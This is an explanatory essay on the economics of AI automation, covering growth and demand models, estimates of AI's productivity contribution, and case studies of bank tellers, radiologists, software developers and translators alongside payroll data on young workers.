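If an occupation accounts for 1 percent of the economy's costs and becomes ten times as productive, total costs fall by 90 percent of that 1 percent, or 0.9 percent. Even if every occupation in a group that accounts for 30 percent of costs became ten times as productive, total costs would fall by only 27 percent. The same resources could then produce about 37 percent more.

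The next gain is usually smaller, because the improved work now makes up less of the total cost. In an example economy of 100 workers, 50 process information and 50 care for people. Everyone earns the same, and buyers always want one unit of care with each unit of information. The table shows what happens if information work becomes more productive and workers can switch freely between the two kinds of work. For comparison, the last column assumes buyers always spend half their money on each.

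| Illustration: output per information worker | Information workers | Care workers | Total output | Total output if spending stays evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 9 | 91 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 1 | 99 | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 | 2 times | Unlimited |

The first tenfold gain raises output by 82 percent and the second by only 9 percent. After the first gain, care workers are as productive as before, but care takes up 91 percent of spending instead of half. Economists call this Baumol's effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. It follows the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, with shares of cost in place of shares of time.

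Employment in information work falls by 82 percent in the first step, and everybody still has a job only because information workers can switch to care work. If none of them could, the economy would still have only 50 care workers, and buyers would want no more information than before. Five people could supply that much, so the other 45 would be out of work and total output wouldn't rise.

### When the slow tasks stop limiting output

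If machines learn to do care work too, the limit in the table disappears. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how this could happen. Investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more investment. Users choose how much computing power automating every task would take, so the simulation can't predict when full automation will arrive.

Some limits on output can remain even after AI does all the work. The GATE model includes the cost of expanding capacity quickly and limits on energy, and users can add a resource in fixed supply, such as land. Users can also choose between two extreme assumptions, that displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they leave the labour force permanently. The model leaves out the creation of new tasks for people, which offset displacement in the United States between 1947 and 1987.

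In *Data-Driven Automation*, Baumol's effect helps to end itself, because machines improve at a task by learning from the data produced whenever someone does it. If tasks are complements, the tasks that machines do badly stay in demand, so data about them keep accumulating and machines eventually get good at them too.

With a fixed stock of machines, the last stage is very slow, because people's share of tasks shrinks as a power of time. For example, if the share fell in inverse proportion to time and reached 10 percent after ten years, it would take another 90 years to reach 1 percent. If the economy can use its output to build more machines, growth becomes explosive, but wages still stagnate in the long run.

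Wages do better in this model if tasks can easily replace one another. Machines may then do mainly the tasks with plenty of data while people keep the others, and wages grow without limit. At any given level of technology, people earn more when their tasks are hard to do without. Over time, however, this also produces the data machines need to take over those tasks.

The two models differ most in what they treat as scarce, which is computing power in GATE and data in *Data-Driven Automation*. In each model, enough of the scarce resource removes the limit, but an economy could have plenty of one resource and still lack the other.

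### Automating the work of beginners

Automation that is profitable for each firm can still make the whole economy poorer. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, CREI, 2026) shows how this could happen when machines take over junior tasks that people have to do before they can do senior ones.

Suppose a profession pays $30,000 a year in the first half of a career and $90,000 in the second. Another job needs no experience and pays $50,000 throughout. A young woman values pay in the second half at 50 cents on the dollar, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 3.5 percent over 20 years. The two careers are worth the same to her, since $30,000 + $45,000 and $50,000 + $25,000 both equal $75,000.

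A machine then becomes slightly cheaper than junior workers. Junior pay falls to $29,000, and senior pay rises to $91,000 because experienced people now work with cheaper junior input. Average pay in the profession is still $60,000, but the career is now worth $29,000 + $45,500 = $74,500 to her, so she chooses the other job. If pay equals what a worker adds to output, she now produces $50,000 a year on average instead of $60,000.

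Output rises at first because the economy still has all its experienced workers. It falls once they retire, because fewer people have trained to replace them. This can happen without any market failure, and a policy that prevented it would hurt somebody, such as the current senior workers who benefit from higher pay.

The argument holds only if machines mainly take over junior tasks, junior work builds valuable experience, and the cost savings are small. If machines take over senior tasks instead, junior pay rises relative to senior pay and more people enter the profession. If the savings are large enough, the productivity gain outweighs the loss of experienced workers.

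The best reply is therefore that AI may cut costs by too much for the argument to apply. Output rises even in the paper's estimate for US industrial robots. The paper finds that robots could do 21 percent of junior tasks and 6 percent of senior ones, and it assumes a cost saving of about 30 percent. Long-run output then rises by 2.6 percent, compared with about 3.5 percent if workers ignored the timing of their pay, so the loss of experience removes about a quarter of the gain. The 2.6 percent includes work at home. Conventional GDP rises by only about half a percent because many people leave the labour force.

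Asriyan and colleagues also compared US industries from 1970 to 2020. Where robot exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated among younger workers, employment fell by about 10 percent more. The workforce also became older, and pay rose more steeply over workers' careers. These results fit the model, but comparisons between industries can't show that total output fell. AI might differ from robots by teaching beginners or by taking over senior tasks as well as junior ones.

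### Firms that lay off each other's customers

Layoffs can also reduce sales at other firms, because laid-off workers spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that automate even though they know this.

Suppose ten identical firms sell to one another's workers. A task costs $100 when a person does it and $80 when AI does it. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and a worker who loses the task replaces 30 percent of the lost income. Each automated task therefore reduces the ten firms' combined sales by $100 × 0.7 × 0.5 = $35. The firm that automates saves $20 but bears only a tenth of the lost sales, or $3.50.

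Every firm therefore does better by automating, whatever the others do. But when they all automate, each loses $35 in sales for every $20 it saves. A firm that held back alone would save nothing and still lose sales because of the other firms' layoffs.

More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss. A monopolist would bear all of it and wouldn't automate in this example. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automated tasks fully corrects the problem. In this example, the tax would be $31.50 per task. A universal basic income would support spending but wouldn't change each firm's reason to automate.

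The trap depends on two main assumptions:

- **Displaced workers don't recover all their lost income.** If they do, the trap disappears. If they move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little, because each gets only part of the extra sales.
- **Owners spend less of their income on the firms' products than workers do.** In the basic model they spend none. If AI cost $30 per task instead of $80, the trap would disappear once owners spent half of their profits on these products. At $80, no amount of spending out of profits would be enough.

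The model also covers only one sector and one period. It measures profits and wages in money, so it can understate the benefit when AI produces more and prices fall.

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, find a less permanent trap in a region whose firms buy AI from outside suppliers. Firms with human teams have to pay salaries even when business is slow, so keeping a team is worthwhile only if local demand is strong. Demand stays strong if all firms keep their teams, because their workers spend what they earn. If all firms automate, demand is too weak for any one of them to rebuild its team. Both outcomes can last, although every firm earns more when they all keep their teams. Temporary payments from automated firms to those with teams could therefore be enough to bring the teams back.

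If automation shifts income from workers to owners, sales and output can fall when owners want to save more than firms want to invest. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario by Citrini Research, has labour's share of US income falling from 56 to 46 percent. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* gives the common reply that every dollar of output is still somebody's income. Owners consume part of it and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment such as data centres. But output equals income in a recession too, so this doesn't rule out a slump.

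Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that such a shortage of investment is unlikely when AI offers so many opportunities, and that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could still stimulate spending.

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) give the strongest reply because they accept that automation can reduce demand in the same way. In their model, AI moves income from workers to owners, who spend less of it. If policymakers don't react, sales, investment and employment fall even though productivity rises. But if the central bank keeps interest rates low enough for full employment, the same technology causes a boom. Workers eventually consume more, because output grows by more than their share of it shrinks.

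Central banks may not always manage this. Automation reduces firms' demand for labour, so real wages have to fall at first to keep everyone employed. Employers rarely cut nominal wages, so prices have to rise to bring real wages down, and the central bank has to accept more inflation. Later, demand may be so weak that even an interest rate of zero is too high. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labour, which lowers firms' costs and supports workers' incomes. They don't predict a slump. The layoff trap is most plausible if displacement is fast, re-employment is slow and governments respond badly.

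### AI's contribution to productivity and labour's share

Official figures for output per hour reflect every influence on productivity, so researchers estimate AI's contribution by measuring savings on individual tasks and multiplying them by those tasks' share of the economy.

Anthropic analysed about a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken a person 3.1 hours alone but took about 15 minutes with AI, a twelvefold gain in speed. Yet Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, which also used Claude's estimates of time saved, put the effect on US labour productivity at only 1.8 percent a year over ten years.

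That estimate didn't allow for failed tasks. In the November data, Claude judged that it had succeeded at 67 percent of tasks in its chat app and 49 percent of those sent through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic lowered its estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year after adjusting for failures. The estimate falls further after accounting for bottleneck tasks that AI can't speed up.

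*AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic's estimates range from 0.7 to 1.8 points and compares them with Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.06 points. The last column below shows each figure compounded over ten years.

| Estimate of AI's contribution | Percentage points a year | Illustration: extra output per hour after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.06 | 0.6 percent |
| Anthropic, low end of the range | 0.7 | 7 percent |
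| Anthropic, adjusted for failed tasks | 1.0 to 1.2 | 10 to 13 percent |
| Anthropic, first estimate | 1.8 | 20 percent |

Acemoglu and Anthropic use the same accounting framework, so their estimates differ because their inputs do. For example, saving 15 percent on work that makes up 4 percent of costs lowers total costs by 0.6 percent, while saving 30 percent on work that makes up 40 percent of costs lowers them by 12 percent.

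Anthropic's figures could be too high, because Claude assessed its own work and people choose tasks that suit it. They could also be too low, because they are based on AI performing no better than it did in 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so the deduction for failed tasks is probably already too large.

None of these estimates shows how much of the gain goes to workers. If AI added 1.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, output per hour would be about 12 percent higher after ten years. But if labour's share of income fell from 56 to 50 percent over those ten years, workers' average pay per hour would be no higher than without AI.

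## Checking the method on four occupations

Machines have taken over part of the work of bank tellers, radiologists, software developers and translators. This section checks the employment formula, N = Q × h, against the history of each occupation. Some of the inputs are on record, but nobody has measured the others, so assumed numbers are marked "(guess)".

### Bank tellers while cash machines spread

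US banks began installing cash machines (ATMs) in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over two of the tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015) gives the figures behind the common account that ATMs eliminated few jobs. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent.

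If a unit of output is one branch, h is 13/20 = 0.65 and Q is 1.43. Their product is 0.93, so urban branches employed about 7 percent fewer tellers than before. Econlife's *Creative destruction from ATMs* (2015), which covers slightly different years, reports that the number of tellers nationally rose from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of ATMs rose from 60,000 to 352,000. Total US employment grew by more than a quarter in that time, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

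Bessen's explanation is that a branch with fewer tellers cost less to run, so banks opened more branches to compete for customers. The remaining tellers also spent less time on cash and more on getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them financial products.

The cost explanation works only if banks respond very strongly to lower costs. Suppose tellers' pay made up 30 percent of the cost of a branch, which is a guess. Cutting the number of tellers by 35 percent would then make a branch about 10 percent cheaper, even if the ATMs were free. For that saving alone to produce 43 percent more branches, the elasticity would have to be about 3.2.

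Banks had another reason to expand. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, connect the long growth in branches with deregulation, which led to a wave of mergers and acquisitions in the 1980s and 1990s. If deregulation alone would have increased the number of branches by 20 percent, which is a guess, and each branch had kept 20 tellers, employment without ATMs would have risen to 1.2 times its old level instead of falling to 0.93. ATMs would then have eliminated more than a fifth of the teller jobs that would otherwise have existed, although total employment fell by only 7 percent.

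If branches would have kept 20 tellers each without ATMs, then ATMs saved jobs only if the number of branches would otherwise have fallen by more than 7 percent. That seems unlikely during a period of deregulation, so Econlife's conclusion that the ATM increased the number of tellers goes too far. In Bessen's figures, new branches made up for most of the lost work, regardless of why banks opened them.

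### Why teller jobs disappeared later

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 608,000 teller jobs in 2006. The number fell to 560,000 by 2010 and 339,200 by 2025, according to the bureau's *Tellers* profile, which forecasts a further 13 percent decline by 2035.

People disagree about whether ATMs or phones caused the fall in bank teller employment. Lichtenberg calls the ATM the classic cautionary example, because teller employment fell sharply over two decades as branch activity shifted. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, blames mobile banking. He argues that ATMs automated a task, while mobile banking automated the whole trip to the bank. The share of customers who mainly used branches fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. He adds that a 2000 law making electronic signatures as valid as ink ones helped banks offer their services entirely online.

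The timing supports Schickling's view, since ATMs had been common for years before the big losses began. Narayanan and colleagues find that the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023. In recent years, banks closed about 5 percent of branches a year in areas where customers were most likely to shop around for better interest rates, compared with less than 2 percent in less rate-sensitive areas. Rate-sensitive customers also tend to be comfortable with digital banking, so banks lose less by closing their branch.

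Studies of mobile networks come closer to isolating the effect of phones:

- In the United States, the number of branches fell by 1.4 percent after fast 3G networks became widely available, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Counties with more people under 55 had twice as many closures as older counties.
- In Brazil, *The impact of information and communication technologies on banks, credit, and savings* finds that the arrival of 4G reduced the number of branches by an average of 11 percent over five years, relative to places without it.

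These effects are smaller than the total US decline of more than 20 percent, so other causes may also have contributed. Keil and Ongena (2024) find in *The demise of branch banking* that closures were also strongly associated with financial fragility at banks and industry consolidation.

Branch closures also explain only part of the job losses. The table combines the available figures, although the later branch count ends in 2023 and the teller count in 2025. In the second row, the figure for tellers per branch is derived from the other two.

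| Relative to the start of the period | Branches (Q) | Tellers per branch (h) | Tellers (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 2004, urban areas | 1.43 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 2010 to 2023–25, whole country | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

About half of the later decline therefore came from fewer branches and half from fewer tellers in each. Phone banking could have caused both, since customers who use it also visit the remaining branches less often. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects newer machines to reduce the number of tellers per branch too. Some ATMs can issue debit cards, and video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several locations.

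Tellers were also losing work long before smartphones. *Credit union market over branched* (CU Times, 2015) reports a consultancy's data showing that monthly teller transactions per branch at credit unions and community banks fell from 11,700 in 1992 to 6,400 in 2014. New branches hid the decline for much of that time. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, but mobile banking better explains why banks stopped opening branches and began closing them.

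Once a branch's transactions fall below a certain number, the bank can hardly cut staff further without closing it. Curinos' *Too Many Tellers Or Too Few Transactions?* reports that transactions per branch fell by 37 percent between 2019 and 2023. In the quietest branches, a full-time teller handled only about 40 transactions a day, largely because staffing was already at its minimum. Human time per transaction can therefore rise even as technology improves. Using transactions instead of branches as the unit would give a very different h.

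As teller jobs disappeared, the median teller's pay rose from 71 percent of the median US worker's in 2010 to 84 percent in 2025. This fits Autor and Thompson's prediction for a job that loses its easier tasks, although a shortage of low-paid workers after the pandemic could have had the same effect.

The decline was hard to predict, even for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In an earlier edition of its *Tellers* profile, from March 2012, the Bureau projected 1 percent growth between 2010 and 2020. It mentioned mobile banking, warned that some areas had plenty of banks and expected fewer customers at the teller window. It had identified the right cause but badly underestimated its effect. The number of full-time tellers in FRED's *Employed full time* series fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 209,000 in 2017.

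### Radiologists and Hinton's prediction

Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, as quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. Ten years later, hospitals are short of radiologists, and some have backlogs of more than a month.

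Hinton was partly right about the technology. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports 25 AI-enabled radiology products on the US market in 2016 and 253 new approvals in the past year. Counts vary depending on what they include, and the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 products.

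But the number of approved products doesn't measure how much work they do. Most of the models in the 2025 count look for a single finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer made up about 60 percent of the total, although these conditions account for a minority of scans. Estimates of the share of US radiologists who use AI range from 30 percent to about half.

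### How much time AI could save a radiologist

A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. A Works in Progress article uses this figure to argue that AI would replace only a small part of the job. A reader of the article objects that the total time includes meals, teaching and interventional radiology, in which doctors perform image-guided procedures. For a radiologist who mainly reads scans, the share could well be more than half.

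The difference greatly affects a forecast. The table leaves out any time radiologists spend checking the AI and any saved time they spend on the same scans.

| Illustration | Reading takes 36% of time | Reading takes 60% of time (guess) |
|---|---|---|
| AI halves reading time | h = 0.82; 22% more scans keep employment the same | h = 0.70; 43% more scans |
| AI does all the reading | h = 0.64; 56% more scans | h = 0.40; 150% more scans |

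For now, h may be close to 1. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist in Michigan who calls himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One that AI adds work because he has to review its output and make more decisions. False positives are a particular problem.

Older software for reading mammograms had the same problem. By 2010, it was helping to read about 74 percent of US mammograms, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, paid extra for its use until 2018. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using the software carried out 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group without the prompts found 68 percent. Many of those who saw the prompts seem to have assumed that an image without one was clear.

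Today's models are far better than that software, but legal and commercial rules still keep most of them from working alone. A tool that assists a doctor only has to match products already on the market, while an autonomous one also has to recognize images it can't read reliably. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace a great many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this and argues that replacement would shift the risk to patients.

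### Why radiologists are in short supply

Some of the growth in scans comes from ageing and population growth rather than AI. Older people use medical imaging at least twice as much as everyone else, and the share of Americans aged 65 or over rose from about 15 percent in 2016 to 18 percent in 2024. If they get two to three times as many scans (the upper figure is a guess), ageing increased the number of scans per person by only 3 to 5 percent. The population also grew by about 5 percent, so together the two changes account for an increase of roughly a tenth in the number of scans.

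Doctors also order more scans for each patient. A busy emergency doctor may order a scan instead of doing a full examination, and a scan offers some protection against a lawsuit. Neither the doctor nor an insured patient pays most of the cost, so a price elasticity describes this demand poorly.

When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, they found that waiting time can matter more than price. At Vancouver General Hospital, productivity rose 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. Imaging per insured American rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, partly because faster results made scans useful in more situations. If the Vancouver gains applied everywhere, which is a guess, the hours needed per insured person would have risen 26 percent for work like X-rays and fallen 19 percent for work like CT. Works in Progress reports that no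 radiologists lost their jobs, but by this calculation, higher volume would not always have been enough to prevent job losses.

The number of training places limits how quickly the profession can grow. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute counted roughly 37,000 US radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2023. If a career lasts 33 years, which is a guess, about 1,100 leave each year. Hospitals offered 1,208 training places in 2025, so the workforce can grow only slowly even if every place is filled. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) reports that diagnostic radiology had 1,241 places in 2026, of which 97.6 percent were filled.

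When demand grows faster than the workforce, backlogs grow and pay rises. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48 percent more than in 2015, or about 10 percent more after inflation. More scans and too few people to read them would have raised pay with or without AI. If AI started to save radiologists a lot of time, the backlogs would shrink first, and employment might not fall for years.

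The shortage is therefore weak evidence that AI creates work for radiologists. It is better evidence that a model can beat doctors at a test while replacing little of their working time. If Katz is right and the rules change, the number of extra scans needed to keep all radiologists employed could rise from almost none to the figures in the lower half of the table.

### Software developers

AI has taken over a much larger share of coding than of radiology. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI wrote about 29 percent of the new Python functions that US developers uploaded to the code-sharing site GitHub at the end of 2024. Output, measured by the number of code changes, rose by only about 4 percent. At Anthropic, AI now writes almost all the code.

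Writing code takes perhaps 30 percent of the time needed to develop software, the middle of Dubach's range. If AI does 90 percent of the coding and adds no checking time, which is a guess, h is 0.73, and employment stays the same if output grows by 37 percent. AI agents increasingly test and repair code as well, so h may be much lower at companies that rely on them.

Nobody has a good measure of Q. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports that developers merged 23 percent more sets of code changes per month than a year earlier, but the number of GitHub accounts grew by about a quarter that year, so merged changes per account didn't rise. A set of changes can also be anything from a spelling correction to a new product. O'Reilly's finding that less of the new code reaches customers is another reason not to treat the volume of code as output.

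At first, vacancies fell for reasons that had little to do with AI. Software job advertisements on the recruitment site Indeed more than doubled during the pandemic, then fell sharply in 2022 and 2023 as interest rates rose and technology companies stopped expanding. In mid-2025 they were still about a third below their early 2020 level. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, reported in early 2026 that advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11 percent in a year, which still left them well below the early 2020 level.

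*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the payroll company ADP to compare developers' employment by age. By mid-2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had continued to grow. A single headcount for the occupation would hide this difference. AI may be replacing junior developers, but beginners also suffer most when companies stop hiring for other reasons.

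### Software that nobody would have ordered before

Two large projects from 2026 show why demand for software is hard to forecast. One was a rewrite of Bun, Anthropic's tool for running JavaScript programs. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days.

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and that the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

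A rough calculation shows how much this changes the decision to start such a project:

| Illustration: rebuilding a large program | Human work | Labour at $250,000 a year | AI | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: six people for 18 months (guess) | 9 years | $2.25 million | $0 | $2.25 million |
| With AI: one engineer and help from a team (guess) | 1 year | $0.25 million | $0.12 million | $0.37 million |

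Human time falls by 89 percent and total cost by 84 percent. If the company would have paid the old cost for the rebuild, AI eliminates eight years of work. If the rebuild is worth $1 million to the company, the company would not have ordered it at the old cost, so AI creates a year of work.

A software rewrite is a good example of the second situation. It can make a program faster or easier to maintain, but customers may notice few new features, so managers have usually found better uses for a team's time. An analyst who adds up the hours AI appears to save on rewrites would be counting jobs that nobody was going to fill.

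The formula N = Q × h still works for the company's total output, but a forecaster can't apply it to this one project because the old output was zero. The forecaster has to know how many projects are worth more than the new cost but less than the old one, and companies rarely keep records of projects they decided not to do.

These two projects probably make the demand look stronger than it is. A translation between programming languages is unusually easy to check, since the new program should do what the old one did. Companies also publicize their successes, and both Anthropic and GitHub sell AI for programming. A program needs rewriting only occasionally, so the extra work may last only until companies have finished the projects they had put off.

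### Translators

Routine translation is a weak bundle because the first draft is easy to separate from the rest of the translator's work. A client can run the text through translation software and use the result, or pay someone to correct it, without consulting the person who would have written the draft. Translating a novel, a contract or an advertising slogan takes more knowledge of the reader and the purpose, so a client has more reason to give the whole task to one person.

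In *Lost in Translation*, Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) studied how machine translation affected translators in the United States by comparing local labour markets with different levels of Google Translate use. Where its use grew by one percentage point more, the number of translators grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that the country would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Job advertisements for foreign-language speakers also grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more.

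The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 58,000 interpreters and translators in 2010 and about 75,000 in 2024, so the estimated 28,000 missing jobs are growth that didn't happen. Adding them would give 103,000, so machine translation may have left the occupation about a quarter smaller than it would have been. Places that use Google Translate more may differ in other ways, such as having more immigrants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Most of the period also came before ChatGPT, whose successors can adapt a translation to a particular reader.

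The official count combines translators with interpreters, who translate speech in places such as courts and hospitals. Interpreters often have to be there in person, and laws can require hospitals or courts to provide them. The number of interpreters could therefore grow while translators lose their jobs, and the total would show neither change.

Translation shows that greater use of a service doesn't have to create work for people. Google announced in 2016 that its system was translating more than 100 billion words a day. If a human translator handles 2,500 words a day, which is a guess, this would have taken 40 million of them. As Jevons would have expected, people used translation much more once it was almost free. But almost none of the extra words needed a human translator, because people used machines for menus, messages and web pages that they would never have paid anyone to translate.

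In the headcount formula, Q must therefore include either all words, with h close to zero for those a machine translates alone, or only the words that clients still give to people. Using all the words for Q but a human editor's time for h would wrongly predict an enormous rise in headcount.

Suppose a translator who corrects machine drafts can handle 5,000 words a day instead of 2,500 (a guess), so h is 0.5. Clients would then have to send translators twice as many words to keep them all employed. If clients instead use only machines for 30 percent of the old work (also a guess) and send translators nothing new, Q is 0.7 and headcount falls to 0.35 of its original level.

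Pay has also weakened. In the Bureau's figures, the median interpreter or translator earned 28 percent more than the median US worker in 2010 but 20 percent more in 2024. These figures leave out the self-employed, who make up a large part of the profession and have less protection when clients cut rates. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers and translators, 36 percent of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced the value of their income. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to answer, but the results are consistent with a weak bundle and limited demand for human translation.

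### Where a forecaster would have gone wrong

In all four occupations, most of the forecast would have been guesswork even with a perfect estimate of the automated share. The amount of work customers wanted from people was harder to predict, and for radiologists, the number available mattered as much as the number hospitals wanted.

| Occupation and period | Human time per unit (h) | Output (Q) | Headcount (N) | Main explanation | How the method could have misled a forecaster |
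|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tellers, 1988–2004 | 0.65 per urban branch | 1.43 | 0.93 | More branches, partly because of deregulation | Holding the number of branches fixed would have predicted a 35 percent loss |
| Tellers, 2010–2025 | About 0.78 per branch | About 0.78 | 0.61 | Customers stopped visiting branches | Extending the earlier growth in branches would have missed the losses |
| Radiologists, since 2016 | Close to 1 (guess) | Up by at least a tenth (guess) | Grows slowly because training places are limited | Little time saved, more scans and a shortage of staff | Treating success at reading images as time saved would have predicted large losses |
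| Software developers, since 2022 | 0.73 (guess) | Not reliably measured | Down nearly 20 percent at ages 22 to 25 by mid-2025, up among older developers | Less junior hiring, while cheaper software makes new projects worthwhile | One headcount would have hidden the difference by age, and old orders would not have revealed the new projects |
| Translators, 2010–2024 | 0.5 when correcting machine drafts (guess) | Huge for machines, unknown for people | About 1.3, including interpreters | Weak bundle, with most new demand going to machines | Counting every translated word as work for people would have predicted a boom |

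## Testing forecasts against payroll and hiring data

Researchers can test a forecast while AI is still changing an occupation, but only if the forecaster predicts more than a headcount. Suppose a forecaster predicts that software will halve the human time per case at the invented claims office and that lower prices will bring in 60 percent more cases, leaving 80 of the 100 staff. Two years later, the office employs 80 people. This matches the forecast, but other explanations give the same number. The prices in the table assume that staff were half the cost of a case, the software is free and the office passes on the whole saving to customers.

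| Illustration: why 80 of 100 people remain | Cases | Hours per case | Price of a case | Vacancies and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software halves the work and lower prices attract clients | Up 60 percent | Down 50 percent | Down 25 percent | Few vacancies at first |
| Software saves a fifth of the work and clients ignore the lower price | Unchanged | Down 20 percent | Down 10 percent | Few vacancies |
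| Clients stay away during a recession | Down 20 percent | Unchanged | Flat or down | Few vacancies, weak pay |
| The office can't find enough staff | Down 20 percent | Unchanged | Up | Many vacancies, rising pay |

If hours per case haven't halved, the forecast was wrong, even if exactly 80 people remain. Headcount can also fail to show a real saving in hours, for instance if the office keeps all 100 people but moves them to a four-day week.

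Few public sources record all of this for a single occupation. Most studies measure only employment, unemployment or vacancies, and compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI.

### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known comparison is the Stanford payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which uses ADP records covering millions of US workers, including the young software developers whose employment fell. The August 2026 revision, which extends the data to June 2026, finds no widespread job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

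The 19 percent is a gap between young people's employment in more and less exposed occupations, not a fall in jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that from November 2022 to June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. At those rates, an exposed occupation that started with 1,000 young workers would now have 890, which is 19 percent less than the 1,100 it would have if it had grown as the less exposed occupations did. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

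The gap was 15 percent in the data to July 2025, so it widened by a little over a third of a percentage point a month. In June, Fortune (2026) had reported about half a point a month. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers.

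A 19 percent gap is compatible with the Danish and Korean surveys, according to which AI was saving its users only 3 or 4 percent of their time. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 100 of them aged 22 to 25. AI reduces the labour needed by 2 percent, output stays the same, and firms would rather hire fewer beginners than dismiss anyone. They need 20 fewer people, so the young group shrinks by 20 percent. A 2 percent fall in the labour needed would have the same effect if its cause were unrelated to AI, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of its cause.

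Brynjolfsson and his co-authors wrote in August that they could not yet say definitively whether AI was responsible. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations also began before generative AI was widely used.

### Whether interest rates explain the gap

The main rival explanation is that the US central bank began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, make this case using 238 million US job postings. Both work for Google, which has an interest in the answer, but their evidence on timing is good. Vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell steeply for the rest of that year. Almost half of the job losses that the payroll study found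 among young software engineers and customer service workers had occurred by June 2023, and few large companies could have reorganized their work around ChatGPT within six months of its release.

A general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to the young. In a profession with equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65, a year in which nobody joined or lost a job would leave no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by a quarter. The older age groups would stay the same size because younger colleagues would move up into them.

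The hiring freeze may have been deeper in exposed occupations because more of their jobs are in industries that Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

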